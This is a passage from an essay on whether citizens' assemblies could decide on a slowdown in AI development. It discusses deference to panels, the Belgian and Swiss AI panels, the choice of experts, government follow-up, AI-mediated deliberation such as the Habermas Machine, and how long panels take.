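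Warren and Gastil could answer that a voter wants the filtered opinion because it is the best available evidence of what she would think after studying the question. The strength of that evidence depends on how the panel divides. Suppose she is 60% sure that she would support a two-year pause in AI development if she studied it, and a panel of 24 votes 17 to 7 against a pause. If she resembles the members, the chance that she would agree with their majority is 17 in 24, or about 71%. By the same reasoning as for a speaker she only partly trusts, her confidence that she would support a pause falls to 38%, and she should change her mind. After a vote of 13 to 11 against, it falls only to 56%, so she should keep her original view.

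Lafont replies that the voter may not know whether she resembles the majority or the minority. The seven dissenters might be those who share her values. If she is waiting for a medical treatment that AI could help to discover, the average member's view is a poor guide to hers, and a panel of 24 is too small to show how people in her position voted. She would need to know each side's reasons, and once she knows them, she is no longer deferring blindly.

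Lafont also thinks that shortcuts fail in practice, because policies need people's cooperation and people who haven't been persuaded won't cooperate for long. British Columbia's experience supports her, because trust in a citizens' panel there did not turn into lasting support for its proposal. Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues found that in the 2005 referendum many voters who knew little about the proposed voting system supported it because ordinary citizens had designed it. It won 57.7% of the vote, just short of the 60% it needed. When the province voted on it again in 2009, long after the panel had ended, support fell to 39%. The wording of the question and the campaign had also changed, so fading memory of the panel may explain only part of the drop.

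Oregon's statements avoid much of this dispute because they give facts and reasons as well as a verdict. Lafont accepts panels that provoke wider debate, for instance by showing the public that its opinion would change if it studied the issue. Researchers could measure how much voters defer to a panel by giving some voters only the panel's vote, others only its findings, and others both. If the vote alone moved people as much as the findings did, Lafont's worry about deference would be well founded.

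### Two panels on AI

The Belgian panel had to say how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should concentrate on over the next five years. These questions assume that development will continue. Members chose their own topics, including jobs, health, education, climate and defence, and experts responded to what they raised. The programme had no expert debate on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The organisers deliberately left out how AI works because they considered members' expertise "social and human, not technological".

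None of the nine messages is about an AI catastrophe. Members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and humans to keep responsibility for decisions in medicine and war. They also wanted global agreements on ethics, climate and social justice, but worried that these might slow Europe's AI development and give other powers an advantage.

Members became much less worried about AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in it rose from 2.6 to 3.8, concern about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and belief that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The panel had begun with demonstrations of 15 AI applications in fields such as health and job placement, which may explain much of the change. It had no comparison group and no test of knowledge, so it is unclear whether members had learned something reassuring or had only seen AI at its best. The Stanford Deliberative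 Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a better design, which compared 202 Americans who discussed Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms in October 2025 with 273 who didn't. That law doesn't deal with catastrophic risk either.

The Swiss assembly came closer to the question of control. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Members spent the first day learning about AI and produced 20 proposals after four days, including a federal AI office, labels for work created by humans and action against cybercrime. They also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. They thought AI might be developing too fast for politics, but they wanted politicians to act without delay rather than AI companies to slow down.

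Neither panel gives much idea of what citizens would decide about a slowdown after hearing Hinton and LeCun disagree. To find out, organisers would have to ask the question directly and give members the strongest case on each side, preferably after the experts had written down what they agree on. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, an essay on an online forum, proposes that assemblies set values and acceptable levels of risk in advance, and later judge whether institutions respected them. Specialists would diagnose accidents, and officials would respond to emergencies within limits an assembly had helped set. Under this division, a panel could say how much worse than a pause a catastrophe would have to be for a 1% risk to justify the pause, but not how much the pause would reduce the risk, which specialists don't know either.

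### Who chooses the experts

Whoever runs a panel picks the question, the speakers and the speaking order. Ter-Minassian (2025) reports in *Democratizing AI Governance* that some members of the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, a panel of 150 people that met in 2019 and 2020, felt that experts were steering them when expert advice clashed with their own priorities. Critics of the European Union's panels on technology complain of "citizenwashing", meaning that organisers design the panels to produce support for policies that officials and companies already want.

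The Swiss assembly shows why people might suspect organisers of influencing a panel's conclusions. A university's AI centre organised it, and one of the members' proposals was long-term funding for research. The members may have reached that view on their own, and universities were the organisations that survey respondents trusted most to develop AI responsibly. But a sceptic would want to know who chose the speakers.

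Oregon's approach partly remedies this, because the campaigns for and against a measure both present their cases. A panel on an AI slowdown could let opposing groups each choose half the speakers and let panel members call additional ones. It would still need a fair way to decide which groups represent the two sides, because people who want a permanent ban on superintelligence and people who want a 14-day delay both favour slowing down.

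### What governments do with the advice

President Macron promised to send the French convention's proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. Members produced 149 proposals. The government put some into a climate law in 2021 but weakened several of the main ones, and Ter-Minassian notes that most never took effect in their original form. In February 2021 the members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

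The Belgian panel presented its messages on 25 May 2024, too late to influence the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, which EU governments had finally approved four days earlier. In a statement published by Press Club (2024), the organisers acknowledged a gap between the law and the citizens' concerns, especially about deepfakes and the environment. The members asked politicians to follow up on their work and said they were surprised by how little interest the Belgian media had taken in it.

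The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly chosen citizens have since given the European Commission 23 recommendations, after discussions that covered AI among many other subjects. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, which commits it to very little.

Governments have treated ordinary consultations on AI no better. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three open calls for comment, none of them widely advertised. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Only one of Colombia's respondents counted as a private individual, and more than half of the respondents there came from academia. The researchers found little sign that officials had responded to the comments. A panel can reach people who would never write to a ministry, but the ministry can ignore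 the panel's advice just as easily.

A government could commit in advance to answering each of a panel's recommendations in writing within three months, or to holding a vote in parliament. Ireland's parliament put its citizens' assembly's most controversial proposal to a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed in May 2018 to end the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The referendum gave every voter a reason to consider the assembly's recommendation before deciding whether to accept it.

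### Letting AI run the discussion

Most assemblies have 50 to 200 members. If the United States held a thousand 100-person assemblies every year, the average adult would wait about 2,600 years for a turn. Some researchers therefore hope that AI could let far more people deliberate.

The best-tested tool is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It finds statements that people who disagree can all support. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

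1. Each person in a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts, from what each person wrote, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winner or the leading few.
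5. People criticise the statement, the system revises it, and they vote on the new versions.

Using rankings has an advantage over asking how strongly people feel, since nobody can gain influence by exaggerating.

The original experiments, published in 2024, had more than 5,000 participants in Britain. People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. A round took about 15 minutes per question. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes.

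These results are good evidence that AI can help small groups find common ground, but much weaker evidence that it can help the public learn, because the participants heard no experts and the researchers measured agreement, not accuracy. A group could agree on a statement about AI risk that is false or too vague to settle anything. The groups were also small, so if a million people took part in groups of five, someone would still have to reconcile 200,000 statements.

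The machine also gave minority opinions too much weight after people had criticised its first draft. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favour AI-assisted deliberation but warn that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views, and that chatbots' tendency to agree with people can make extreme opinions more extreme. Giving minority views too much or too little weight could distort a debate about catastrophe, in which a worried or a sceptical minority might be right.

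Enríquez and colleagues would limit AI to prompting people to reflect, summarising contributions and keeping discussions civil, while people make every judgement themselves. They also think deliberation is slow by nature, because people need time to understand each other and reconsider. AI can shorten the paperwork but not the time people need for this.

Shortening the paperwork for citizens' panels is worthwhile. In Belgium the organisers used a version of GPT-4 to summarise some of the discussions, and the results largely matched the facilitators' notes, with a few details missing. The main problem was poor sound from laptop microphones. Automated moderation already works on a larger scale. In December 2022 more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed virtual-reality bullying on a Stanford platform that uses software to manage speaking turns. The technology company Meta commissioned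 the exercise.

Using AI to mediate debates about AI creates an extra problem, because the companies that build the best models would be supplying the mediator for a discussion about whether to restrict them. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern such tools. A public body could reduce the risk by publishing the system's instructions, running the same contributions through rival models and having people check a sample of the summaries. The Swiss members stressed that they had deliberated without AI.

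### Whether a slowdown is long enough

A panel can finish well within a slowdown of one or two years.

| Panel | Members | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's reviews | 20 to 24 | 4 or 5 days |
| Swiss assembly on AI | 40 | 4 days over two weekends, with a report three months later |
| Belgian panel on AI | 60 | 4½ months from invitations to presentation |
| European panel on democracy | About 150 | 3 months |
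| French climate convention | 150 | About 9 months |
| British Columbia's assembly | 160 | 11 months |

The longer panels are the better comparison for AI because their members had to work out their own proposals, while Oregon's judged a measure that someone else had written. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests how much preparation an AI panel might need. He wants 100 randomly chosen Americans to select the documents that set the values of AI models sold to the government, and he would brief them for three months before their two-year term.

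Governments usually take longer to act on a panel's findings than the panel took to reach them. Ireland's assembly voted on abortion in April 2017, and the referendum was held 13 months later. France passed its climate law more than a year after the convention reported. In a one-year slowdown, a nine-month panel would leave three months for legislators to act and for everyone else to find out what the members had learned. A two-year slowdown would leave time for a panel, a public campaign and a vote, if the government had settled the panel's question and selection rules before the slowdown began.

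Ter-Minassian describes the opposite worry, that AI develops too quickly for public deliberation to keep up. The worry is reasonable at the present pace, and a slowdown would ease it, but would not by itself make people notice a panel's report. Oregon could rely on a pamphlet it already sent to voters, whereas the Belgian organisers invited journalists to all three weekends and very few came.
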